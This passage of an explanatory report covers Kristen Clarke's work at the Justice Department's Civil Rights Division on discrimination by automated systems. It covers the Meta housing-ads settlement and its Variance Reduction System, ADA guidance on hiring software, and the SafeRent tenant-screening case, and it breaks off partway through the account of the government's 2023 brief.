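# Kristen Clarke and civil-rights enforcement against discriminatory automated systems

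## Clarke's career, the law of discrimination and her 2021 argument about algorithms

Kristen Clarke is an American civil-rights lawyer. From May 2021 to January 2025 she headed the Civil Rights Division, the part of the US Justice Department that enforces federal laws against discrimination. By then landlords, lenders, employers and advertisers were leaving many of their decisions about people to automated systems. The term covers software and algorithmic processes, including AI, that automate work or help people make decisions. Congress had passed no general law on such systems, but Clarke argued that existing civil-rights law applied to them, so a landlord could not use software to turn away tenants because they were Black. Her division applied that argument to Meta's housing ads, tenant screening and hiring tools. The administration that took office in 2025 abandoned much of the legal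 theory behind her argument.

Clarke began her career in 2000 as a trial attorney in the Justice Department division she later ran. According to the speaker biography in William & Mary's 2023 conference programme, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, she then worked on voting rights at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and in 2011 moved to the New York Attorney General's office, where she led the civil rights bureau. In 2015 she became president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a nonprofit founded in 1963, when President Kennedy asked private law firms to take up civil-rights cases. The Senate confirmed her to lead the Justice Department division on 25 May 2021 by 51 votes to 48. Since March 2026 she has been general counsel of the NAACP, the oldest of the large American civil-rights organisations.

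### Online hate and a bill about data

Clarke's involvement with technology grew out of her work on hate crime. On 1 May 2017, the day after Taylor Dumpson took office as the first Black woman to lead the student government at American University in Washington, a masked man hung nooses and bananas with racist messages around the campus. Andrew Anglin, publisher of the neo-Nazi website the Daily Stormer, then posted her name, photograph and links to her Facebook account, and urged his readers to "troll storm" her, meaning to flood her with abuse. The Lawyers' Committee and its partners sued on her behalf. In *Dumpson v. Ade* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia awarded her about $601,000 in damages and $124,000 in legal fees. It held that the troll storm had interfered with her equal enjoyment of a public accommodation (a business or institution that serves the public)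 because of her race and gender.

In a Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law press release, *National Civil Rights Organization Wins Lawsuit Against Daily Stormer and White Supremacists*, Clarke called the ruling historic, the first to find that racist trolling can interfere with access to a public accommodation. The precedent is narrower than that description suggests. The defendants never answered the complaint, so the court accepted its well-pleaded allegations without hearing opposing arguments. The court applied the District of Columbia's own human-rights statute, and the public accommodation was the physical campus, with its restaurants and gymnasium, which Dumpson had become afraid to use. The court did not address whether a website can itself be a public accommodation.

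Clarke wanted Congress to settle that. In August 2018 she and David Brody, a lawyer on her staff, argued in The Hill's *It's time for an online Civil Rights Act* that the older public-accommodations laws "did not anticipate the Internet" and should be extended to large online platforms. People could then sue trolls who drove them off a platform, and companies would be accountable for designing their platforms in a discriminatory way. Clarke made the same request to the House Judiciary Committee in April 2019, at a hearing on hate crimes and white nationalism (Clarke, 2019, *Statement of Kristen Clarke*). She also told the members that white nationalism is white supremacy with a more palatable name.

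She had just won that point with Facebook, whose rules had banned white supremacist posts but allowed white nationalist and white separatist ones. The company dropped the distinction in March 2019 after nine months of pressure from her organisation. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *National Civil Rights Group Secures Critical Victory*, Clarke welcomed the change and, foreshadowing her later work, demanded that Facebook be open about any AI it used to enforce the new rule.

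Clarke's work at the Lawyers' Committee that most resembles what she later did in government is a model bill. Her organisation and the advocacy group Free Press Action published it on 11 March 2019 for members of Congress to draw on (Free Press, 2019). "It is time to update our toolkit for the data economy," Clarke said in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law release. *The Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act of 2019* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2019) would bar companies from processing personal information in ways that discriminate in advertising or offering housing, jobs, credit, insurance or education. It would require all but small businesses to audit their data practices for discrimination every year, and would treat any business selling to the public over the internet as a public accommodation. A person whose rights a company violated could sue for $16,500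 per violation or three times the actual damage, whichever was greater, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division could also sue.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination claim, and nearly every dispute over automated systems depends on the difference between them. Both concern a protected characteristic, meaning a trait, such as race, sex or disability, on which a given law forbids discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating people differently because of that characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

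Take an invented warehouse company that rejects every applicant with a gap of more than six months in their work history. The rule does not mention race. Applicants from two racial groups fare as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Rejected under the rule | 40 | 50 |
| Share who pass | 80% | 50% |

A treatment claim fails here without proof that the company adopted or applied the rule because of race. An impact claim does not require this proof. It has three steps, and the burden of proof shifts between the parties at each step.

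1. The rejected applicants must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Group B passes at 62.5% of group A's rate (50 divided by 80). Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treated anything under 80% as a warning sign, though courts also ask whether the gap could be chance.
2. The company must then show that the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for instance with evidence that people with long gaps really do perform worse in the warehouse. If it cannot, it loses.
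3. If it can, the applicants may still win by pointing to an alternative that serves the company as well with less disparity, and that the company refuses to adopt. A short skills test that 76% of group A and 70% of group B pass might do.

If a machine-learning model that weighs several hundred facts about each applicant replaces the rule, the pass rates may stay the same, but the first step gets harder because nobody can easily say which "particular practice" produced them. Since 1991, employment law has partly addressed this problem by letting plaintiffs challenge a decision process as a whole if they show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The 2019 model bill would have shifted that burden by having courts presume that a machine-learning algorithm cannot be separated into parts unless the company proved otherwise. This technical change would have spared plaintiffs an expensive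 fight over the inner workings of a system they had never seen.

Which statutes allow an impact claim is a patchwork. When Clarke took office, the position was roughly this:

- **Employment.** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows one. The Supreme Court said so in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress wrote the theory into the statute in 1991.
- **Housing.** The Fair Housing Act, the 1968 federal law against discrimination in housing and housing advertising, allows one under a 2015 Supreme Court decision. The same decision warned that a statistical gap is not enough unless the plaintiff identifies a policy that causes it.
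- **Disability.** The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to use tests or standards that screen out people with disabilities unless the job requires them.
- **Credit.** Regulators and lower courts had long read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to allow impact claims, without a Supreme Court ruling to settle the matter.
- **Federally funded programmes.** Title VI of the Civil Rights Act itself reaches only intentional discrimination. Agency regulations went further and covered effects, but since 2001 only the government, and no private plaintiff, could enforce that part.

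The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which is what most people would invoke against a police department or a court, requires intent.

### What the division can do

To make a company change its software, the division has to go to court, reach a settlement or rely on persuasion, because it cannot order the change itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Rights*, an archived page on the division's work under Clarke, includes examples of each method.

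Suits and settlements carry the most force, especially settlements signed by a judge, because violating one means defying a court. In 2022 the division reached a settlement with the University of California over online lectures at Berkeley that deaf students could not follow. It bars the university from relying solely on YouTube's automatic captions. The Meta settlement of the same year also went before a judge.

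The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division can also file a statement of interest, a brief that gives a court the government's view of the law in a case to which it is not a party. This takes fewer resources than bringing a lawsuit, but the judge is free to disagree. In July 2024, the division filed a statement in a New Hampshire lawsuit over robocalls that used an AI-generated voice, arguing that private plaintiffs may sue over intimidating calls under the Voting Rights Act.

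The division can use guidance to tell companies how it interprets the law, but guidance does not bind courts, and a later administration can withdraw it. The division can also coordinate other agencies. President Biden formally gave it that job for AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, but the assignment lapsed when the order was revoked in January 2025. By October 2024, the division had convened the heads of federal civil-rights offices four times. The joint statement of April 2023, in which four agencies said that existing law applies to automated systems, was an earlier example of such coordination.

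Under Title VII, the division can sue state and local governments as employers, while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles private employers. The division's authority over private companies covers discrimination by citizenship status, under immigration law. This helps explain an early software case of Clarke's tenure, from August 2021. Ascension Health Alliance, a hospital group, had programmed its employment-eligibility software to email all its non-citizen employees asking for a new check of their papers, even when none was due. The division settled the case without relying on any theory of algorithms, because the software was doing what the employer had programmed it to do.

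### The keynote of December 2021

Clarke set out her general argument on 14 December 2021, seven months into the job. She spoke at the first of three online listening sessions on personal data and civil rights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, held to gather material for a report. NTIA (2022) lists her as the first speaker of the first day. Brody, her co-author from 2018, sat on the panel that followed.

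In *Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke Delivers Keynote on AI and Civil Rights*, Clarke began with the trade in personal data. Data brokers, platforms and advertisers compile profiles of consumers, and much of this data goes into algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. She warned that the process is so opaque that people find its decisions increasingly hard to challenge, and that an algorithm trained on records of past decisions can end up "baking in" the inequality those records contain.

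In her clearest example, a programmer gives a hiring system only the résumés of people already hired by a company's biased managers, so the system screens new applicants with the same preferences. She said seemingly neutral lending algorithms can amplify old biases around race and home ownership. She was more positive about the technology in education, where it can match students with mentors and tutors, but she worried about its use in admissions, in sorting students and in school discipline. On criminal justice, she named predictive policing, facial recognition and risk assessment, but said little more than that the government must be vigilant.

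In response, Clarke cited only existing laws: the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Titles VI and VII, the Americans with Disabilities Act and "a host of other federal civil rights statutes". She described disparate treatment and disparate impact as the two traditional theories of discrimination, but did not say which statutes allow which theory.

Clarke then announced four lines of work. For enforcement, staff were studying the case law, outlining fact patterns that might arise under each statute and looking for lawsuits in which to file statements of interest. The division had also started a speaker series with outside experts as part of its outreach, was joining other agencies' efforts to write AI guidelines, and was considering whether new guidance or legislation was needed. The division was still building its expertise, and she announced no AI case that day.

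### How far the argument reaches

The baking-in argument is strongest where the historical data records people's decisions. A model trained on past hires learns whom managers liked rather than who did the job well. Deleting race from the data does not fix this, because postcodes, schools and gaps in employment carry much of the same information. Clarke also said that AI is only as unbiased as its programmers and its data, but her own example suggests that the data matter far more, since a fair-minded programmer would get the same result from those résumés. The argument therefore relies heavily on disparate impact, because there may be no one involved who intended to discriminate.

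Lending is a harder case because a bank's records show who repaid, which is a fact about the borrower rather than a loan officer's opinion. If past discrimination left one group with less wealth and so with more defaults, a model can predict repayment accurately and still reject that group more often. The bank then has a decent answer at the second step of an impact claim, and the outcome depends on whether another model would predict as well with a smaller gap between groups. Clarke's speech did not distinguish this situation from the hiring one, though existing law may well provide a remedy for the hiring case and none for the lending case.

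One of Clarke's examples was software that some employers used to rate candidates' facial expressions and tone of voice in video interviews. She warned that it could shut out people whose disabilities affect their face or speech. Such a tool can fail a deaf applicant even if every past hiring decision was fair, because it measures something irrelevant to the job. Disability law handles this fairly well, since a single applicant can object to being screened out without compiling statistics on a group.

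As for opacity, the diagnosis is right but the statutes she listed do only part of the work. Lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. Employers mostly need not, and a rejected applicant who never learns that software was involved has nothing to sue over. The division can demand a company's model and data once it is in litigation, but it first needs some reason to look. Yearly audits, which the 2019 bill would have required, were meant to close that gap, and nothing in the 2021 list replaced them. (Software does have one advantage over a human manager here: an investigator who gets hold of it can run it again with the applicant's details changed.)

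As an official, Clarke called the existing legal tools powerful, after saying as an advocate that the toolkit needed updating. The two statements conflict somewhat, but less than they seem to. Her main complaint in 2018 was that public-accommodations law might not cover websites, and she did not claim in 2021 that it did. Housing, credit and employment law already applied whatever technology a company used. An enforcement official also has to work with the statutes she has, and Clarke did leave open the possibility of new ones.

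Clarke said lawsuits would not be enough, because a case can remedy discrimination on its own facts but protecting everyone requires "early intervention in the design and development process". By the time a plaintiff has the numbers to prove a disparity, the system may have rejected thousands of people, and a ruling against one company leaves its competitors' systems running. She gave a different reason in a 2022 speech on racial equity, *Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke Delivers Remarks at George Washington University*, saying that litigation alone cannot repair the damage done over generations by redlining, the practice of denying loans to minority neighbourhoods. Her redlining settlements made banks pay for new lending. Trustmark National Bank, for example, put $3.85 million into subsidising loans in Black and Hispanic parts of Memphis. The speech did not discuss AI, and it is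 not obvious what the equivalent would be for people rejected by a hiring algorithm.

Her later remarks on AI emphasize her earlier argument more than they develop it. When she opened a meeting of agency civil-rights officials in January 2024, she again described an approach built on enforcement and education, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Readout of Justice Department's Interagency Convening on Advancing Equity in Artificial Intelligence*. Her farewell address of January 2025, *Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke Delivers Remarks Honoring Martin Luther King Jr*, covered policing, voting, lending and hate crimes. It did not mention AI, though she said she was covering only a small part of the division's work. She does not appear to have made a major public statement on the subject since leaving office.

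## The Meta housing-ads case, 2022 to 2026

The best-known software case of Clarke's tenure began before she took office. Facebook had faced complaints about discriminatory ads since 2016, according to Reuters (2022). In August 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, an official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint against the company under the Fair Housing Act. HUD investigated and charged Facebook with discrimination on 28 March 2019. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the charge, which required the Justice Department to sue within 30 days. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) records that the two sides postponed that deadline while they negotiated. On 21 June 2022, Clarke's division and the federal prosecutors in Manhattan filed the lawsuit against Facebook, by then renamed Meta, together with the settlement.

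The National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil-rights groups sued Facebook in March 2018, and a year later the company agreed to remove many targeting options from ads for housing, jobs and credit. The agreement did not cover the algorithm that picks which users see an ad, so that problem was left for Clarke's division.

### Three practices and two legal theories

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) challenged the ad system at three points, starting with the menus from which advertisers chose their audience. Until 2019, landlords could press a button to hide an ad from all women. They could also exclude people whom Facebook had classed as "Moms of grade school kids", as interested in wheelchair ramps, or as having an African American "multicultural affinity". Facebook promised in November 2016 to switch off the ethnic categories for housing ads, but a year later it was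 still approving rental ads that used them.

The government also objected to Lookalike Audience, a tool that used machine learning to find users similar to those on a list the advertiser supplied, such as its existing customers. After the 2019 deal, Facebook stopped using sex, age, postcode and religious views in the housing version, which it renamed Special Ad Audience. This made little difference, because Facebook's other data could stand in for the missing fields. When testers supplied an all-male list, the audience that received the ad was 99% male with the old tool and more than 95% male with the new one.

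The remaining practice was ad delivery, in which Facebook's algorithms choose who within an advertiser's audience sees an ad, favouring users they predict are likely to click. To test this, the government placed more than 150 ads for real homes in two neighbouring New York towns, one over 60% African American and the other over 90% White. It aimed them at equal numbers of Black and White users who lived nearby and were similar in income, age and sex. Over more than 80,000 deliveries, Facebook disproportionately showed ads for the mostly White town to White users and ads for the mostly Black town to Black users. The government called the gap substantial and highly statistically significant, but its complaint gives no figure for it. Academic researchers had found that an ad picturing a Black family was less likely to reach White users than an otherwise identical ad picturing a White family.

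The complaint includes a version of the baking-in argument from Clarke's 2021 keynote. People whom advertisers had excluded from housing ads before 2019 could not click on them, so an algorithm trained on old clicks would underestimate their interest.

Government lawyers pleaded both disparate treatment and disparate impact against all three practices. Disparate treatment is simple to claim against a button that hides ads from women. It is much harder to claim against ad delivery, because Black users could be kept from seeing homes in a White town without anyone at Facebook deciding to do so. The lawyers argued that Facebook had still discriminated intentionally, because it chose to give its algorithms data on race and sex (or close proxies) and failed to correct the results. They also alleged that Facebook had recognised in 2018 that its delivery algorithms involved disparate treatment.

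A court might well have rejected that argument, because knowing about an effect is not usually the same as intending it. Under the impact claim, the government could have won without proving intent. Facebook could have answered that showing people relevant ads is a legitimate aim, and the dispute would then have been over whether it could do so with less skew. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the settlement contains no finding of liability. No judge ruled on either theory, so the case set no precedent on them.

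### What Meta agreed to

Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads by the end of 2022. It also had to keep the 2019 limits on targeting and give the Justice Department 30 days to object to any new targeting option. Most importantly, it had to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would bring the audience that sees a housing ad closer to the audience eligible to see it.

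When the parties signed the settlement, the VRS did not exist and they had not decided how well it had to work. The settlement gave them until December 2022 to agree on numerical targets. If they failed, it would lapse and the government could continue its lawsuit, which gave Meta a strong reason to build a system that worked. In January 2023 they told the court that they had agreed on targets, and this extended the settlement to four years, ending on 27 June 2026.

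The civil penalty was $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. Meta earned about that much from advertising every half-minute in 2021. The complaint had asked for damages for the people affected, but the settlement provided none, so its value depended almost entirely on whether the changes to the ad system worked.

Clarke called the settlement historic. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, she said it was the first time Meta had agreed to end an algorithmic targeting tool and modify its delivery algorithms in response to a civil-rights suit. The suit was also the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. In the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, published once the targets were in place, she said that monitoring Meta "should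 send a strong signal to other tech companies". She also promised to ensure that the VRS "addresses and eliminates" discriminatory delivery, which is more than the targets require.

### How the VRS works

For each housing ad, the VRS compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who has seen the housing ad. The system weights users by impressions (single showings of an ad), so a user who saw 900 ads in those 30 days counts three times as much in the eligible audience as one who saw 300.

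Meta then has to divide the impressions by sex and race. It takes sex from users' profiles. It does not store race, so it estimates each user's race from the racial breakdown of people with the same surname in census data and the racial make-up of the area where the user lives. Meta assigns a user to a group using a 50% probability threshold, and adds random noise to the totals to keep anyone from identifying individuals.

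The gap between the two audiences is called the variance (which has nothing to do with the variance of ordinary statistics):

**Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|**

Take an invented ad for a flat:

| | African American | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible impressions | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of delivered impressions | 30% | 20% | 42% | 8% |
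| Difference, in points | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The differences add up to 20 points, and half of that is the variance, 10%. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced impression is counted twice, once for the group that gained it and once for the group that lost it. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 10 of every 100 impressions away from African American users, eight to White users and two to the "Other" group.

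The formula measures variance in percentage points, so it allows large proportional shortfalls for small groups. Suppose African American users make up 5% of eligible impressions. An ad that reached no African American users could still have a variance of 5% if no other group was underrepresented, and it would pass even the stricter of the settlement's two thresholds. This is awkward for a housing remedy because an advertiser with a home in a mostly White area may well be targeting an audience with few African American users.

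To reduce the variance, the VRS changes bids in the auction that Meta runs whenever it has space to show a user an ad. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), each ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, plus a score for the ad's quality. If the bid is $5, the chance of a click is 2% and the quality score is 0.03, the total is 0.13, and the ad loses to a rival with 0.14. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.3, the total rises to 0.16 and the ad wins. A multiplier below one lowers the total and makes the ad less likely to win.

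A machine-learning model adjusts the bid up or down based on the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user that excludes race and sex. The summary presumably still contains some information related to both, or the model could not predict whose impressions would narrow the gap. Meta's engineers tested the system on live ads before extending it to every housing ad in the United States. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported a significant improvement on the company's own fairness metric.

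The legal targets are for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold of 5% or 10%. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions do not count. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. For race at the 10% threshold, Meta had to reach 69.7% of ads by April and 80.1% by December, then stay at the December level until the settlement ended.

### What Guidehouse verified

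The settlement required an independent reviewer to check Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. In Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers May to August of that year, the firm found that Meta had met every target:

| Variance threshold | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Achieved | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
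|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta exceeded the targets by 3.4 to 8 points. Even so, about one in six ads with at least 300 impressions had a racial variance above 10%, and more than a third had one above 5%.

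Guidehouse received totals for each ad from Meta but had no records of individual users or impressions. It recalculated the variance and coverage from those totals, and its results matched Meta's exactly. The match is good evidence that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly, but it cannot show that the totals were right.

For the earlier steps, Guidehouse created a synthetic dataset of 10 million users and 10,000 ads, and compared Meta's processing of it with its own. Meta's sampling of users looked random. When Guidehouse applied a 60% threshold for assigning race instead of Meta's 50%, coverage rose or fell by at most 2.3 points. When it recalculated the real figures, counting every ad with doubtful data as a failure, race coverage at the 10% threshold fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still well above the target. The errors Guidehouse could look for were therefore too small to matter. However,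 it ran no test ads and received no information about what the VRS cost advertisers.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues, who work at Princeton and the University of Southern California, tested the system from outside by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on, and once undeclared. Meta's rules require advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and White men and women. The researchers tested each of the six ads three times for race and three times for gender, which gave them 36 pairs.

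The VRS reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 race tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. There was less gender variance to reduce, since it was already under 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the VRS.

Along with these gains, the VRS cut the average number of people an ad reached by 9.82% across all 36 pairs and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%. The two figures largely reflect one effect, because each ad had a fixed budget. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, which Meta's ordinary algorithm showed mostly to Black users, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups being compared. This is levelling down, where a system narrows a gap by giving one group less without giving the other more.

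The finding on variance depends partly on how the baseline was estimated. Outsiders cannot see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the VRS on. Those ads were therefore bound to look fairly close to the baseline. The result is still credible because ads as different as golf and hair products reached similar audiences, which would be odd if the system did nothing. The estimated baseline of 42% Black and 58% White is also close to the makeup of the listed people whom Meta could link to real accounts, who were 43% Black and 57% White.

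The cost figures have other limits. The two copies of each ad went to separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have differed. The experiment covered one state, with tiny budgets and no housing ads, and declaring an ad as housing may have effects besides applying the VRS. After publication, Imana and colleagues corrected an error in their reach and cost figures for men, but this did not change their conclusions. An average rise in cost seems well supported, but the increase for a large property company could differ from 12%.

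Their criticisms of the settlement's terms do not depend on the experiment. The terms count impressions instead of people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score as perfectly balanced between the sexes. Every ad also counts equally towards coverage, however large the campaign, so Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. They had no evidence that Meta left out its largest ads, but Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the sizes of the ads that passed and failed. The terms also had no safeguard against levelling down, such as a rule that total impressions must not fall.

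Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit ads, where no legal targets applied, but it had much less effect there. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black when the ad was undeclared and 43–44% Black when it was declared as housing. When it was declared as a job or credit ad, the audience was 55–60% Black and variance was still above 10%. The evidence is thin because it comes from one ad tested on three audiences, but it suggests that the court-enforced targets mattered more than whether the VRS nominally covered an ad.

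Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons with the VRS, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost. The extra cost therefore came from Meta's design and was avoidable, at least at this scale. They did not offer budget-splitting as a finished solution, since equal spending does not guarantee equal impressions and most advertisers do not know their audience's race. They suggested that Meta could split budgets itself using its estimates of users' race. That might be legally riskier than the VRS, because Meta would be sorting individual users by race to sell housing ads, which is close to what the government had sued it for. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the study.

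### The end of court oversight

There is little public record of the case after the administration changed in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, was last updated on 21 January 2025. It lists five Guidehouse reports, from June 2023 to October 2024, and the firm revised the last one in December 2024. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, the Manhattan prosecutors' page for compliance news, is dated 24 January 2025. Five more four-month reporting periods were due to end before the settlement expired. Guidehouse may have kept reporting to the department and Meta, but no later report seems to be public.

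No public source appears to confirm whether oversight ended on 27 June 2026 as planned, or whether Meta has kept the VRS running since. Early termination would have needed the court's approval. The last clear sign of Meta's intentions comes from late 2024, when it was planning to extend the system to insurance and other financial ads.

Meta has to run the VRS only while the settlement is in force. If the company has switched the system off, the government could not revive its old case, because it gave up the claims it had in June 2022. It would have to sue over Meta's later conduct, and it would probably look for proof of intent, because it has since turned against disparate impact. Private plaintiffs could still bring an impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, but they would have to show the skew in delivery without Meta's internal data.

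## Hiring tools and tenant screening from 2022

On 12 May 2022, about six weeks before it filed the Meta case, Clarke's division at the Justice Department published guidance on how tools that rate job applicants can violate the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) issued its own document on the subject the same day. Clarke had warned about such tools in her 2021 keynote. The US Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* is a short overview in plain language. The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022) is longer and answers questions about particular tools. In the US Department of Justice's press release, *Justice Department and EEOC Warn Against Disability Discrimination*, Clarke said the guidance would help people with disabilities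 know their rights and help employers avoid discriminating.

The agencies wrote separately because, as under Title VII, the Justice Department covers state and local governments and the EEOC covers private companies. The EEOC also covers the federal government. Private companies with fewer than 15 employees fall outside the ADA's hiring rules.

### How a hiring tool can violate the ADA

According to the EEOC, the most common mistakes employers make are using software that screens out people who could do the job, failing to adapt a test for someone who needs it, and using software that asks about disabilities when it should not.

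One of the agency's examples is video-interview software that judges problem-solving ability from speech patterns. Suppose a firm hiring an accountant uses such a tool and rejects everyone who scores below 60. An applicant with a stammer scores 45 because the software treats her pauses as a sign of confusion. She has lost a chance at the job because her disability lowered her score, which is what the EEOC means by screening out. This is unlawful if she can do the essential parts of the job, with a reasonable accommodation if she is entitled to one. The firm would have little defence, since a stammer doesn't stop someone from solving accounting problems.

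Suppose she warns the firm that her speech may lower her score. That counts as a request for a reasonable accommodation, meaning a change in how the employer normally does things, even if she never uses the phrase or mentions the ADA. The firm can ask for medical evidence. It must then offer her another way to show her ability, such as a written test, unless this would involve significant difficulty or expense. If she told the software vendor instead and the vendor ignored her, the firm would probably still be responsible, even if it never heard about her request.

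The remaining violation would be using the software to ask her, before any job offer, whether she had a speech disorder. Employers generally cannot ask applicants about disabilities or give them medical examinations at that stage.

The EEOC explained that vendors who advertise their tools as "bias-free" have typically compared average scores by race or sex and adjusted the tool to narrow the gaps. Comparing averages is not much help with disability, because the same tool affects different people differently. The US Department of Justice gave the example of a state transport agency whose software works for blind applicants but discriminates against those with autism or epilepsy. A memory test that is accurate for most people will still fail a blind applicant with an excellent memory if she has to play a video game to take it.

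The EEOC also described a chatbot that rejects anyone with a significant gap in their work history. Someone who had stopped work for medical treatment could challenge that rule without group statistics, but only if she found out about it.

Both agencies encouraged employers to tell applicants how they would be assessed, but neither said that the ADA always requires it. Without that notice, an applicant with a stammer who assumes that a person will watch her interview has no reason to ask for a different test. The lack of a notice requirement was the guidance's biggest weakness, but the agencies could not have fixed it there because guidance cannot create new duties.

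### What happened to the guidance

The EEOC took its disability document off its website in early 2025, after Andrea Lucas became acting chair. The law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) lists it among several removals, along with a May 2023 document on AI and Title VII. *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025), from the law firm K&L Gates, dates the removal of the 2023 document to 27 January. The disability document was still missing on 21 March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). All that remained was a page on AI and the ADA with broken links and a YouTube video. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, where Clarke once worked, has a copy of the disability document on its website.

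In July 2026 the Justice Department's document was still on its disability-law site, with no withdrawal notice, and still referred readers to the missing EEOC document for more detail.

Neither document was binding, so the removal did not change what employers have to do. The ADA itself bans screening out qualified people, requires employers to accommodate applicants, limits medical questions before a job offer, and requires that tests measure the skill in question and not the applicant's impairment. Other parts of the guidance were only advice. The US Department of Justice told employers to examine hiring tools before using them and regularly afterwards, but the ADA does not separately require such checks.

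Enforcement is more likely to have weakened than the law. The EEOC has cut many of its in-house statisticians and labour economists, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). These cuts matter more for race and sex claims than for disability claims. The agency's enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028 still listed AI as a priority in March 2026, but the National Law Review found no mention of AI among the priorities Lucas had set out publicly. Under Clarke, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued any state or local government over an AI hiring tool, so no court tested its reading of the ADA in such a case.

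### Mary Louis and the SafeRent Score

Clarke's division took its argument about tenant screening to court in a case that private plaintiffs had filed in May 2022. Mary Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman, had applied for a flat in Massachusetts. The building's manager, Metropolitan Management Group, wrote back that the outside service it used to screen tenants had denied her tenancy. She offered references from landlords and employers, but Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She ended up paying $200 a month more for a flat with fewer amenities in a high-crime area. This is Louis's account as Judge Angel Kelley summarised it in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), and it was never tested at trial.

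The service was the SafeRent Score, a number from 200 to 800 that SafeRent Solutions calculates from a person's credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment record and evictions. A landlord chooses the lowest score it will accept, and SafeRent then sends a decision to accept, decline or accept with conditions. Landlords cannot change the formula, and SafeRent does not tell them how much each factor counts.

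Louis objected mainly because the score ignored her federal housing voucher, under which a local agency paid about 69% of her rent directly to the landlord. The score also counted debts unrelated to rent. She argued that scoring applicants this way disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants, who were more likely to use vouchers and tended to have lower credit scores. In October 2021, the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for White consumers.

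SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because it was not a landlord and made no housing decisions. Metropolitan had told Louis that it could not override the screening, so neither company accepted responsibility for turning her down.

### The government's brief and the 2023 ruling

On 9 January 2023, Clarke's division, HUD and the federal prosecutors in Massachusetts filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (US Department of Justice, 2023). They addressed two questions of law but took no position on whether the score was discriminatory.

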